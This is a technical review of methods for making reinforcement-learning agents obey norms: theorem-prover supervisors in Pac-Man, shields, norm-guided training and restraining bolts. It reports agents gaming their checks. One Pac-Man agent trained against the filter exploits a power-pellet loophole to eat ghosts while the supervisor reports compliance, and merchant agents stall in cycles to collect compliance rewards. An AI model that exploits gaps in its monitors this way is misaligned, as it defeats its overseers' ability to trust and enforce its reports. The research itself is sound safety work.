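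The first paper's tests were smaller, with 100 games per norm base and agents trained for only 100 games. In those tests the hungry agent ate no ghosts under the vegan norm, but the longer tests show that perfect compliance over 100 games does not guarantee perfect compliance in general.

Neufeld's dissertation adds a norm base in which two norms conflict directly. Pac-Man is obliged to eat the orange ghost when he is close to it, and this duty takes priority over the vegan ban. The dissertation reports an average score of 1,344 and 0.034 orange ghosts eaten per game, but these figures are inconsistent. A score so far above the vegan average implies about two-thirds of a ghost per game, so 0.034 is probably a misprint.

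On a laptop, SPINdle took at most 97 milliseconds to draw its conclusions in the vegan games. When no action complied, scoring the actions took 45.6 milliseconds on average and at most 114. These delays don't matter in Pac-Man, but the supervisor runs before every action, and the delays grow with the number of rules. Neufeld and colleagues expect the method to suit applications where transparency and oversight matter more than speed.

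### Why the supervised agent still ate ghosts

Whenever the supervisor finds no compliant action, it saves a report with the positions of all the characters and the moves that were available. The researchers used these reports to trace the 2022 violations. In 2,000 games, all but one happened in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side of Pac-Man. The exception happened in a dead end, with a ghost blocking the only way out. Neufeld and colleagues argue from the layout of the maze that these are the only two situations in which a vegan Pac-Man has no compliant move.

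The supervisor worked as intended in those situations, since no better action was available by then. But Pac-Man could often have avoided them by taking a different route several moves earlier. The supervisor judges only the next move, so it does not stop Pac-Man from eating a power pellet while ghosts are approaching from both sides. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route crosses a private road that it may not use. The supervisor intervenes only when the car gets there. If the street leading to the private road is one-way, the car must then either trespass or reverse illegally.

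In a preliminary run of 100 vegetarian games, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost without the supervisor reporting a violation. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter the cell of a power pellet at the same moment, the game makes the ghost scared before determining which of them gets eaten. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule applied and the move counted as compliant. The researchers then marked the places in the maze where this could happen and forbade Pac-Man to enter them when a ghost was near. In another 100 games under this rule, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts.

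That episode shows the main practical advantage of explicit norms. The researchers found the cause of a violation, wrote a rule against it and tested the rule without retraining the agent. But they note that a person has to spot each trap and that there may be no sensible rule that avoids it. In the 1,000-game runs, the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts even without the extra rule, probably because it had learned to stay out of parts of the maze that held no food.

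### A policy that takes no account of the filter

The cautious norm base was meant to stop Pac-Man from eating ghosts by keeping it from eating power pellets, since the ghosts become scared, and therefore edible, only after it eats one. Pac-Man can still win without power pellets because it needs only the ordinary food pellets, but it won just 13.9% of its games.

Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons. The forbidden cells act as extra walls, which create dead ends where dangerous ghosts can trap Pac-Man. More importantly, the agent learned its policy in a maze without those walls. Its best action may be to walk through a forbidden cell, and its second-best may be to stop. The supervisor removes the best action, so Pac-Man stops. Its situation is the same at the next move, so it stops again, and it can stay there until a ghost kills it.

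The over-cautious norm base forbids two regions that contain food as well as the power pellets, which makes winning impossible. Pac-Man obeyed and lost all 1,000 games. The supervisor never trades compliance for success, which is desirable for a ban on killing people but perhaps not for a parking rule.

Pac-Man committed more violations under the two norm bases with permissions than under the plain vegan norm, which may be another effect of separating the norms from the policy. In these two norm bases, the supervisor's record of the ghosts Pac-Man has eaten triggers a defeater that lifts the ban. Under the all-or-nothing norm base, Pac-Man committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, 42 of them with permission. Under the switch rule, it committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. Under the plain vegan norm, it ate only 43 ghosts, so it committed at most 43 violations.

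Neufeld and colleagues believe that the points for permitted ghosts drew the agent into situations where a first violation was unavoidable. This danger is plausible, because a permission that takes effect after a violation makes the violation more rewarding. But the evidence is weak, since a rise from 43 violations to 55 or 57 in 1,000 games could easily be chance. The explanation also requires the agent to keep learning from its rewards while under supervision, whereas the paper otherwise describes a policy already learned.

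### Training with the filter switched on

If the problem is that the agent learned without the filter, an obvious remedy is to use the filter during training. Neufeld tried this in a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost and one power pellet, under the vegan norm.

| When the filter was on | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Only after training | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
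| Only during training | 54.8% | 223 | 0.478 |
| During and after training | 80.5% | 417 | 0.138 |
| During and after training, with the power pellet's cell also forbidden | 81.2% | 401 | 0 |

The second row shows how much a filter the agent was not trained with can hurt performance in a small maze, where Pac-Man has few safe places to go. Training with the filter on more than made up for this loss.

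Using the filter only during training worked poorly compared with keeping it afterwards. The agent never tried the forbidden moves, so their Q-values stayed at the initial value of zero. If all the permitted moves in a state had negative values, a forbidden move looked best once the filter was removed.

The fourth row is the most troubling, because Pac-Man ate ghosts while the supervisor was running and reporting no violations. The agent had learned to exploit the power pellet loophole by entering the pellet's cell at the same moment as a ghost, which earned it 200 points and counted as compliant under the norm base. This had been a rare accident in the earlier experiments, but an agent that trains against a checker has an incentive to find whatever the checker misses. Forbidding the pellet's cell closed the loophole, and Pac-Man then ate no ghosts and won more often than an agent with no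 norms.

In the full-sized maze, training with the filter achieved little. A hungry agent trained with the filter ate about 1.5 ghosts per game when it played without it. Violations are sometimes unavoidable in that maze, and the agent still received 200 points for each one during training. When the filter stayed on during play, the results were about the same as for an agent trained without it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) instead uses the supervisor's verdicts as a second training signal.

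### Shielding

The supervisor resembles a well-known technique for safety constraints. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a filter called a shield, which engineers compute before the agent starts to learn. They need an LTL safety formula, meaning one that says something bad never happens, and a rough model of how the environment can behave. The computation has three steps:

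1. Translate the formula into an automaton and combine it with the model.
2. Treat the combination as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves, and find every state from which the agent can avoid a violation for ever.
3. In each of those states, allow exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another of them.

The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions in advance, as the supervisor does, or wait for the agent to choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe.

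Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the second step with a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second and possibly none flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The level can therefore rise by 6 litres before the valve may close, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93. A filter that looked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and would then have to either let the tank overflow or break the rule by closing the valve too early. Pac-Man's supervisor has the same kind of problem in a corridor.

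| | Shield | Normative supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers must supply | A safety formula and a model of the environment | A norm base, including rules about what each action counts as |
| When it works out which actions to allow | Before training | Before each move |
| How far ahead it looks | As far as necessary | One move |
| Rules that span several moments | Part of the formula | Only if the program stores past events as facts |
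| Exceptions and priorities | Someone must resolve them when writing the formula | The theorem prover resolves them |
| If a violation is unavoidable | It has no safe action to offer | It picks the action with the best score |
| If the norms change | Engineers compute a new shield | The new norms apply from the next move |

The shield's guarantee is much stronger. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent will never violate the formula, whatever it has learned, if the model covers everything the environment can do and the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation that nobody could then prevent.

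Both conditions are a problem for norms. A shield for □¬danger would keep the pacifist merchant at home, and if the merchant had to keep moving, no shield could be built. The supervisor avoids this difficulty because it can fall back on the least bad action.

Chance also makes shielding harder. A classical shield blocks any action that might lead to a violation, however unlikely. In vegan Pac-Man, it would have to forbid the power pellet whenever randomly moving ghosts could conceivably trap Pac-Man afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines shields that tolerate a small risk instead. The common kind blocks an action if it raises the risk of disaster too much at that step. The paper shows that this does not guarantee a limit on the total risk, because the small increases allowed at each step can add up.

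They also prove that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and allow every safe policy. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be sent to either of two rooms. Each room has a fatal door and a harmless door, and the agent's risk of dying must not exceed 50%. A policy of taking the fatal door only in the first room is within the limit, and so is a policy of taking it only in the second. A shield that allows both policies must allow the fatal door in both rooms, so it also allows a policy under which the agent always dies. Heck and colleagues propose shields that stay within the limit by ruling out some safe policies.

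Researchers have also used shields in Pac-Man, but to protect the agent from the ghosts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), the shield looked ten steps ahead to keep a Q-learning agent from being caught. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a version of the game with about 100,000 states and a safety bound of 0.01. No one has run a shield and the supervisor on the same norms and the same maze, so the comparison is based on what each method can express and prove.

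*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the limited use of shielding to the formal methods expertise and engineering work needed to build a model. It presents a more convenient version of Tempest, the tool that was not ready in time for the Vienna group's LTL experiments. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that engineers update as the agent gathers data about its environment. However, the agent may have to try actions the shield does not allow to find out whether they are safe.

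## Training the agent on the supervisor's verdicts

A filter can remove a forbidden move, but it can't teach the agent to avoid situations where every move is forbidden. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* therefore moves the theorem prover into training, a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. The agent can break norms while it learns, but it receives a penalty for each violation. Q-learning passes this penalty back to the moves that led up to the violation, as it does with any other reward.

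### A second reward for compliance

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and receives the ordinary reward for its task.
2. The supervisor combines the labels of the state with the norm base, and SPINdle works out whether the norms forbid that action.
3. The agent receives a second, normative reward, which is −1 if the action is forbidden and 0 otherwise.
4. The agent updates two separate sets of Q-values, one for the task and one for the norms.

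The normative Q-value of an action estimates how many forbidden moves will follow from it, with later ones discounted. Neufeld calls a policy ethical if no other policy has a higher expected normative return. An ethical policy may still include violations if it keeps them to a minimum. The aim is to find the ethical policy that earns the most ordinary reward.

Learning with several rewards at once is called multi-objective reinforcement learning, and Neufeld compares two ways of choosing an action from the two sets of values:

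- Linear scalarization adds them up. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(task) + w · Q(norms), where w is a fixed weight.
- Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning ranks them. The agent keeps only the actions with the highest normative value and picks the one with the highest task value from these. In general the higher objective only has to reach a threshold, but Neufeld sets the threshold at zero, the best possible value.

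Suppose Pac-Man can go north and eat a scared ghost, or go east, where there is a small chance that the ghosts will trap it later. The task values are 310 for north and 240 for east, and the normative values are −1 and −0.1. A ranking agent goes east. An agent using the weighted sum goes east only if w is greater than about 78, because at smaller weights north's higher task value outweighs its larger penalty.

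### The size of the penalty

Neufeld proves that a policy which is ethical under one penalty is ethical under any other. Raising the penalty for each violation from 1 point to 10 multiplies every policy's expected normative return by ten, so the policies stay in the same order. In the example, the normative values become −10 and −1, and the ranking agent still goes east.

The result depends on giving every violation the same penalty, so it doesn't help a designer who thinks some violations are worse than others. It also depends on keeping the penalties separate from the task reward. With the weighted sum, making the penalty ten times larger reduces the weight needed in the example from 78 to 7.8, so the designer has to choose a weight instead of a penalty. Neufeld relies on the method of Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors to choose the weight. The ranking method needs no weight. The theorem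 is about the best possible policies, and an agent may not have found one by the time its training ends.

### Results in two mazes

The first experiments used the small one-ghost maze. The norm base requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under further norms, eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent. Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games and tested it over 1,000.

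Both ways of combining the objectives led to the same policy. It won 82% of its games and ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games, while an agent trained on the score alone won 68.5% and ate 851. When Neufeld also switched on the filter during play, the agent won 86.3% and ate one ghost, through the power-pellet loophole. Most of the 142 violations were therefore avoidable, but the agent hadn't learned to avoid them. The filter alone had lowered the win rate to 46.6%, so the training helped the agent play well under supervision.

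Neufeld then added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost and retrained the agents. SPINdle no longer derived any ban, so the agents received no penalties and played exactly like the agent trained on the score alone.

In the full maze, the agent has to approximate its Q-values as a weighted sum of features. After 300 training games, the results over 1,000 test games were:

| Trained on | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
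|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Score only | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Score and norms | No | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Score and norms | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

The paper concludes that training works better than filtering here, but the difference between 34 and 43 ghosts could easily be chance. The lower figure for the two methods combined is harder to attribute to chance.

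All the agents in the table that learned from norms used the weighted sum. The ranking agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate any norm. Approximate values are rarely exactly equal, so the normative objective probably determined every choice and the score had no effect.

The features also limit which norms an agent can learn. When Neufeld permitted eating blue ghosts but not orange ones, the agent went on avoiding both, because its features recorded how many ghosts were near but not their colour. With separate features for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. With the filter on, an agent trained on the score alone ate no orange ghosts and needed no new features.

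### When every action breaks a norm

The yes-or-no verdict fails when no action is compliant. Once the pacifist merchant is in a dangerous cell, for example, it is violating the ban on danger whatever it does:

| Action under attack | Ban on danger | Duty to negotiate | Yes-or-no penalty | Number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Broken | Broken | −1 | 2 |
| Try to flee | Broken | Broken | −1 | 2 |
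| Unload goods | Broken | Obeyed | −1 | 1 |

All three actions receive the same penalty, so the merchant chooses among them by task reward and fights to keep its goods. When Neufeld trained the merchant with norm-guided learning, it learned the primary duty but not the fallback. It took the right road and avoided the second dangerous area, but it fought in the first.

Violation counting, which Neufeld published in 2024, restores the difference by also recording how many norms each action violates. The agent then chooses in three steps:

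1. Keep the actions with the highest normative Q-value.
2. Of these, keep the ones that violate the fewest norms now.
3. Of these, take the one with the highest task value.

With this addition, the merchant unloaded its goods in the first area and avoided the second, as intended. Counting the duties an action leaves unmet requires no extra run of the prover, because the conclusions that show whether the action is compliant also give the count.

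Some conflicts between duties remain difficult. In Plato's dilemma, going to dinner and going to hospital each break one duty, so a learning agent would choose whichever earned more reward. Neufeld suggests weighting violations, but this would bring back the problem of choosing numbers.

If the norm base ranks two directly contradictory norms, an agent that obeys the stronger one receives no penalty. This seems right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. It is less satisfactory if the agent caused the conflict, because the agent then has no incentive to avoid causing it again.

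### Breaking a norm now to avoid breaking it later

The agent considers long-run normative value before immediate violations, so it may break a norm it could have obeyed. Neufeld tested this on a map with four dangerous areas. The merchant can't avoid the first. It can then enter the second and commit no violations after that, or go around it and be forced through two more. The trained merchant entered the second area and unloaded its goods whenever bandits attacked. A filter that looks only one move ahead would have sent it around.

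The discount factor affects this choice. With γ = 0.9, two violations five and eight steps away weigh 0.59 + 0.43 = 1.02, slightly more than one violation now. If they were seven and ten steps away, they would weigh only 0.83, so the merchant would take the detour and commit more violations in total.

The normative Q-value also counts forbidden moves, not the norms each move breaks. An agent may therefore prefer one move that violates three norms to two moves that violate one each, because the number of norms violated only breaks ties.

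### Putting the violation count first

Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based the normative reward on the number of norms an action violates, so an action that violates two norms receives a reward of −2. The agent first minimises the expected total number of violations and then maximises its score. The learning algorithm treats normative values within a small tolerance as tied, which gives the score some influence even when those values are only approximate. When the agent estimates its future score, it considers only the actions that remain after it applies the normative objective.

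Schiehl tested this in the small maze with two kinds of agent. One stored its Q-values in a table, and the other, a deep Q-network, estimated them with a neural network. He trained five copies of each agent for 19,000 games and tested each copy over 1,000. The results table shows averages over the five copies.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, score only | 81.8% | 526 | 586 |
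| Table, norms first | 95.5% | 556 | 37 |
| Neural network, score only | 94.5% | 735 | 993 |
| Neural network, norms first | 95.0% | 545 | 1.2 |

Four of the five norm-trained networks ate no ghosts, even without a filter. However, the network agents could not choose to stop, so their task was slightly different from that of the other agents. The amount of training also mattered. After 9,000 games, the norm-trained agent with a table still ate 118 ghosts, not much better than Neufeld's 142.

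Luck also made a large difference to training in the copies. The five agents that used a table and no norms won between 68% and 90% of their games and ate between 290 and 846 ghosts. Neufeld's agent without norms resembles the worst of these five, so the 2022 results may overstate how much norm-guided training improves play.

Schiehl tested a contrary-to-duty obligation in a short corridor with two ghosts, two power pellets and no food. Pac-Man must not eat a ghost, but if it does, it should eat the orange one. When Pac-Man could stay still, it did so in every test game and lost without eating anything. When Schiehl allowed it to move only east or west, both of which led to eating a ghost, it always went towards the orange one. The first result shows that the agent did not treat the fallback as permission to eat orange ghosts. The second is weaker evidence, because a trained agent repeats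 the same behaviour, so the test amounts to one choice between two directions.

After 9,000 games of training, the norm-trained network won only 3% of 1,000 games in the full maze and ate 1,188 ghosts. A network trained on the score alone also did badly, winning 17% and eating 1,080 ghosts. Neither had learned to play, so the results are weak evidence about the normative method.

### Storing the prover's answers

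Running the prover after every training step is slow. Schiehl's norm-trained tabular agent took 971 seconds to train and test, compared with 214 seconds for the one without norms.

Much of this work is repeated, because the prover's answer depends only on the action and the labels that the norms mention. Neufeld therefore runs the prover once, before training, for every combination of these labels and every action, and stores the number of violations in a table called the normative filter. The agent looks up its penalties in this table, and a supervisor can also use it to filter actions during play.

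For the pacifist merchant, the table took 484 milliseconds to build. It cut the time for 3,000 training games from 4,542 to 21 milliseconds, a reduction of 99.5%, or 89% including the time to build the table. After about 330 games, the table has saved as much time as it took to build.

The pacifist norms mention very few labels, but the number of combinations doubles with each added label, as it does in the translation into LTL, so a complete table for full-sized Pac-Man would be impossible. A designer would have to leave out combinations that can't occur, such as Pac-Man being in two cells at once.

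### Training compared with filtering

Training mainly helps the agent plan ahead to avoid violations, rather than reach a point where it has no compliant action left. But the supervisor no longer checks each action, so a trained agent can break a norm even when a compliant action is available. This is most likely in situations the agent rarely met in training. In Neufeld's method, the violation count of an action the agent never tried stays at zero, so the agent treats that action as compliant.

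Changing the norms also takes more work, because the agent has to learn again from scratch. Neufeld's dissertation suggests leaving the filter on during retraining to block avoidable violations. The Q-values also don't show which norms an action breaks. A partial remedy is to run the prover during play only when the stored count for the chosen action is above zero, and have it produce a report.

The dissertation recommends using both methods together, and the experiments support this, at least for Pac-Man. Scaling up is harder. As late as 2026, Neufeld and colleagues wrote that most norm-sensitive methods were designed for modest state spaces.

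Neither method handles deadlines, such as a duty to reach the market by sundown, unless another part of the program keeps track of them.

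## Penalties for violations: restraining bolts and automata

Whether a deadline applies depends on what happened earlier, but the supervisor's theorem prover evaluates only the current state. Other methods give the agent a memory by attaching an automaton to each norm. The automaton tracks whether the norm is in force, and the agent's reward changes when the automaton reaches certain states.

### Rewards that depend on the past

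In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward for a step depends only on the current state and the action. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, list simple instructions that such a reward cannot capture. For example, a robot should bring coffee only after someone has asked for it, close doors it has opened, and enter a restricted area only after getting permission.

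Suppose two robots are in the same restricted room. One got permission ten minutes ago and the other never asked. If the state records only a robot's position, both are in the same state, so any reward based only on the state is the same for both. A reward that differs between them must depend on their histories, which makes it non-Markovian. Q-learning can't use such a reward directly, because it keeps one estimate for each action in a state, regardless of what happened earlier.

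The obvious remedy is to record in the state whether the robot has permission. A designer can do this by hand for one simple norm, but it becomes difficult when norms have several triggers and deadlines. An automaton built from a temporal formula tracks the necessary information automatically.

### From a formula to an automaton

The robot breaks the rule about permission if the LTLf formula ¬permission U restricted is true, meaning that it is in the restricted area at some moment without having received permission at an earlier one. To build the automaton, we work out what is left to check after each moment:

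- If the robot is in the restricted area, the formula is true and nothing is left to check.
- If it is elsewhere and receives permission, the formula can no longer become true.
- If neither happens, the same formula is left to check from the next moment on.

These outcomes become the states of the automaton.

| Present state | Robot is in the restricted area | Robot is elsewhere and gets permission | Neither |
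|---|---|---|---|
| No permission yet | Violated | Permission given | No permission yet |
| Permission given | Permission given | Permission given | Permission given |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A longer formula can involve more conditions to check, so its automaton can need more states. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the formula's length, but Brafman and colleagues note that most automata are small enough in practice.

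The automaton's states can be paired with the environment's, as in the methods for LTL formulas. With a three-state automaton, a building with 100 rooms then has up to 300 combined states. The next combined state depends only on the current one and the action, so the Markov property holds again and Q-learning works. But each additional norm multiplies the number of states, and ten norms with three states each could make the problem 59,049 times as large.

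### Paying the agent to satisfy formulas

In Star Wars, a restraining bolt is a device that limits a droid to the behaviour its owner wants. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) uses the name for a set of LTLf formulas, each with a reward. Whenever the run so far satisfies one of the formulas, the agent receives that formula's reward on top of its ordinary one.

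The bolt and the agent may observe different things. In one test, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It observes where the people and the items are, but not how old anyone is or what each person has already received. The bolt has that information, and its rule is to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and to give no alcohol to minors. The bolt gives the robot only rewards and the states of its automata.

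De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the best policy from this limited information. Their proof assumes that the bolt's next observation depends only on the agent's own observations, the automata and the action. This assumption was reasonable in the test, where the guests sat in fixed places. If an adult and a minor could swap seats without the robot detecting it, the robot could not determine whom to refuse.

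With two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute of simulation. In the arcade game Breakout, the researchers used the same bolt to make two agents clear columns of bricks from left to right. An agent that could shoot at the bricks trained for five minutes, and one that could only bounce the ball trained for an hour. Because the researchers chose the time limits so that training would always find a policy that followed the rule, these tests show that the method can work but not how reliably it does.

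They do not guarantee that a trained agent will satisfy the formulas, because a bolt may demand something impossible. Unlike a standing prohibition, which has no end point, their formulas also described tasks that an agent could finish, and each episode ended when it did.

### Suspending a norm at a cost

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) instead penalize the agent for violations. They write each norm as an LTL formula with a weight that reflects its importance. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, the norm's automaton stays in its current state for that step, and the agent receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, with later penalties discounted.

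Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot in a two-room home, with a discount factor of 0.99 and four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not interrupt people who are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits. In another, there is broken glass, and at each step a person has a one-in-eight chance of walking into it. The expected penalty for ignoring the glass for even one step is 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

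In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who has an 80% chance of still being on the phone when it arrives. The expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. If the robot then leaves the glass on the floor forever, the penalty for the dirty room is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up.

That decision depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.996, the penalty for the permanently dirty room would be 250, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. One alternative is to minimise the average penalty per step over an endless run, but then temporary violations would not count at all.

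The method also requires knowing all of the environment's transition probabilities, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Neufeld and colleagues add that the paper discusses conflicts between norms but not permissions or contrary-to-duty obligations.

### Why paying for compliance makes the merchant stall

Restraining bolts work with model-free learning, so in 2024 Neufeld and colleagues tried to use them for norms. The obvious approach, rewarding the agent for satisfying a compliance specification, also rewards it when a conditional norm doesn't apply, because the specification is true whenever the norm's condition is not met. For example, a merchant that must not fell trees is rewarded at every step it spends away from trees.

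The miniature map illustrates the consequences. The merchant earns 50 points for each extraction and 100 for each item it delivers, and the bolt adds r points for each step of compliance. Starting from the dangerous cell, the merchant has three possible policies: obey and deliver only the ore, fell the tree as well, or stall by trying to flee from the bandits, an attempt that always fails. After 15 attempts, the damage reaches its maximum and the merchant loses 50 points.

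| Policy | Return from the task | Return from the bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Fell the tree | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stall | −50γ¹⁵ | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) |

Obeying has to beat both alternatives. Felling the tree forfeits one payment, so r has to exceed the same threshold as a penalty for felling it:

r > 50 + 100γ⁶

Obeying beats stalling if the proceeds of the journey, plus the avoided loss of 50 points, are worth more than the five extra payments. This gives:

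r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

With γ = 0.9, r must be above 103.14 and below 59.99, which is impossible. The total returns for a few values of r show what happens instead:

| Payment per step | Obey | Fell the tree | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401 | **436** | 387 |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | **625** |
| 110 | 792 | 787 | **863** |

The merchant fells the tree if the reward is below about 74 points and stalls if it is higher. Neufeld and colleagues also saw agents stall in their experiments, getting stuck in cycles to prolong the episode.

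The calculation withholds the payment only when the merchant fells the tree. Strictly speaking, a formula that begins with "always" stays false once the agent has broken it, so the merchant should lose every later payment too. A payment of 22 points would then be enough to deter it from felling the tree. But if the payment is above about 21.6 points, the merchant does better by stalling for a few steps before finishing its journey than by going straight to the market, so there is still no value that works.

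Changing the discount factor could help. At γ = 0.8, a payment of 78 points would work even against a merchant that stalls and then finishes, although the range of suitable values is only about three points wide. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the agent's main task.

Another remedy that De Giacomo and colleagues allow is to give the reward only at the end of an episode. A single reward on delivery for never having broken the norm would have to exceed 50/γ⁶ + 100, or about 194 points, and the merchant would have no reason to delay. But after one violation, the merchant could no longer earn the reward, so it would have no reason to obey for the rest of the episode.

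### Penalties instead of payments

Neufeld and colleagues reverse the method. Their normative restraining bolt pairs each norm's violation specification, a formula, with a penalty, and the agent loses that many points when the formula becomes true. Steps on which the norm does not apply now earn nothing. On the miniature map, stalling therefore returns about −10 points, far less than obeying. As a result, any penalty above 103.14, however large, makes the merchant obey.

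The automata read the agent's actions and the state's labels. A program can store each automaton as a small table, so checking a norm during training takes much less computation than running a theorem prover.

The idea of representing a duty by what follows its violation comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson. Smiley, in *Relative necessity*, summarises Anderson's definition: an action is forbidden if doing it entails a sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does. In symbols,

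Op = □(¬p → s)

Here □ means "necessarily", not "always", and s originally meant something like "there is a liability to sanction". Anderson added the axiom ¬□s, which states that the sanction is avoidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stig Kanger independently proposed an equivalent definition around the same time, and Leibniz had anticipated both.

This definition does not solve the problem of fallback duties. All the theorems of standard deontic logic follow from it, so the usual translation of Chisholm's sentences still leads to a contradiction. It also has only one sanction, which either applies or doesn't. If the sanction were unavoidable, everything would be obligatory, because the sanction would follow whatever anyone did. Anderson rules this out with an axiom that the sanction is avoidable, but a merchant that has to cross a dangerous cell can't avoid it.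 *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst, 2008) describes another version, which Anderson proposed in 1967. It uses a stricter kind of "if … then", and the constant stands for "the violation" or "the bad thing". In this version, an unavoidable violation no longer makes everything obligatory, but there is still only one constant for every kind of violation.

A normative restraining bolt instead has a separate sanction for each norm, and the agent can add the sanctions together. A merchant that can't avoid one sanction can therefore still lower its total by avoiding others.

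### Exceptions and repeated violations

Neufeld and colleagues represent a permission as a reward that cancels a penalty. Their "environmentally friendly" merchant loses 100 points whenever it extracts wood, but gets 100 points back if it was carrying no wood at the time. The first extraction therefore brings no net penalty, and the second brings a penalty of 100 points. The trained merchant extracted wood once and then stopped.

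The refund has to equal the penalty. If the refund were 120 points, the merchant would earn 20 for using its permission, which would turn the permission into an incentive. The same thing would happen if someone later repealed the ban but left the exception in place. In defeasible deontic logic, a leftover exception would have no such effect, because its only function is to block a rule that no longer exists.

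Repeated violations need special treatment as well. Once a violation specification is true, its automaton stays in the "violated" state for good. The agent would go on losing points after it had stopped misbehaving, and a further violation would cost it nothing extra. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each penalty, in one of two ways:

- For a duty that applies at single moments, or a duty to achieve something by a deadline, the automaton returns to its initial state.
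- For a duty to keep something true until a deadline, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation.

The second rule resembles Kasenberg and Scheutz's suspension of norms. Suppose the merchant must stay out of danger from the time it picks up ore until it reaches the market. If it enters a dangerous cell on the way, the duty still applies after it leaves that cell. Returning the automaton to its initial state would cancel the duty until the merchant picked up ore again.

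### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues gave the pacifist merchant's two norms separate penalties:

| Norm | Violation specification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of danger | ◇danger | 5 |
| Unload if attacked in a dangerous cell | ◇(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) | 120 |

They set the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market, which forced it through the first dangerous area but not the second. If we ignore discounting and suppose that the merchant spends one step in each area it enters, the penalties are:

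| What the merchant does | For danger | For not unloading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloads in the first area, avoids the second | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Unloads in both areas | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fights in the first area, avoids the second | 5 | 120 | 125 |
| Fights in both areas | 10 | 240 | 250 |

A single formula that combines both norms is false in all four rows, but the rows can be ranked by their penalties. The merchant loses 5 points for entering the first area whatever it does there, but it can still avoid a 120-point penalty by unloading. The fallback duty therefore affects its choice even after it has violated the primary duty.

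After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant unloaded in the first area and avoided the second, although the road through the second had more resources. Neufeld and colleagues explain that without the reset, the merchant would have entered the second area, because after the first violation it would have been punished whether or not it did.

A penalty of only 5 points keeps the merchant out of danger. In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues calculated that the smallest sufficient penalties for these norms are even lower, at 2.9 for danger and 67.7 for failing to unload. For a different norm base, which banned danger but included no duty to unload, the penalty for danger had to be 57.5. The fallback duty to unload probably explains the difference, because a merchant that has to surrender its goods on the dangerous road gains little by going that way.

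However, the example does not test the automata's memory. Both norms apply at single moments, so their automata return to the initial state after every reset. The bolt then has the same effect as an ordinary penalty for certain actions in certain states. The "early" merchant, which must reach the market before sundown or lose 50 points, is a better test of memory. It learned to take a shorter, less profitable route.

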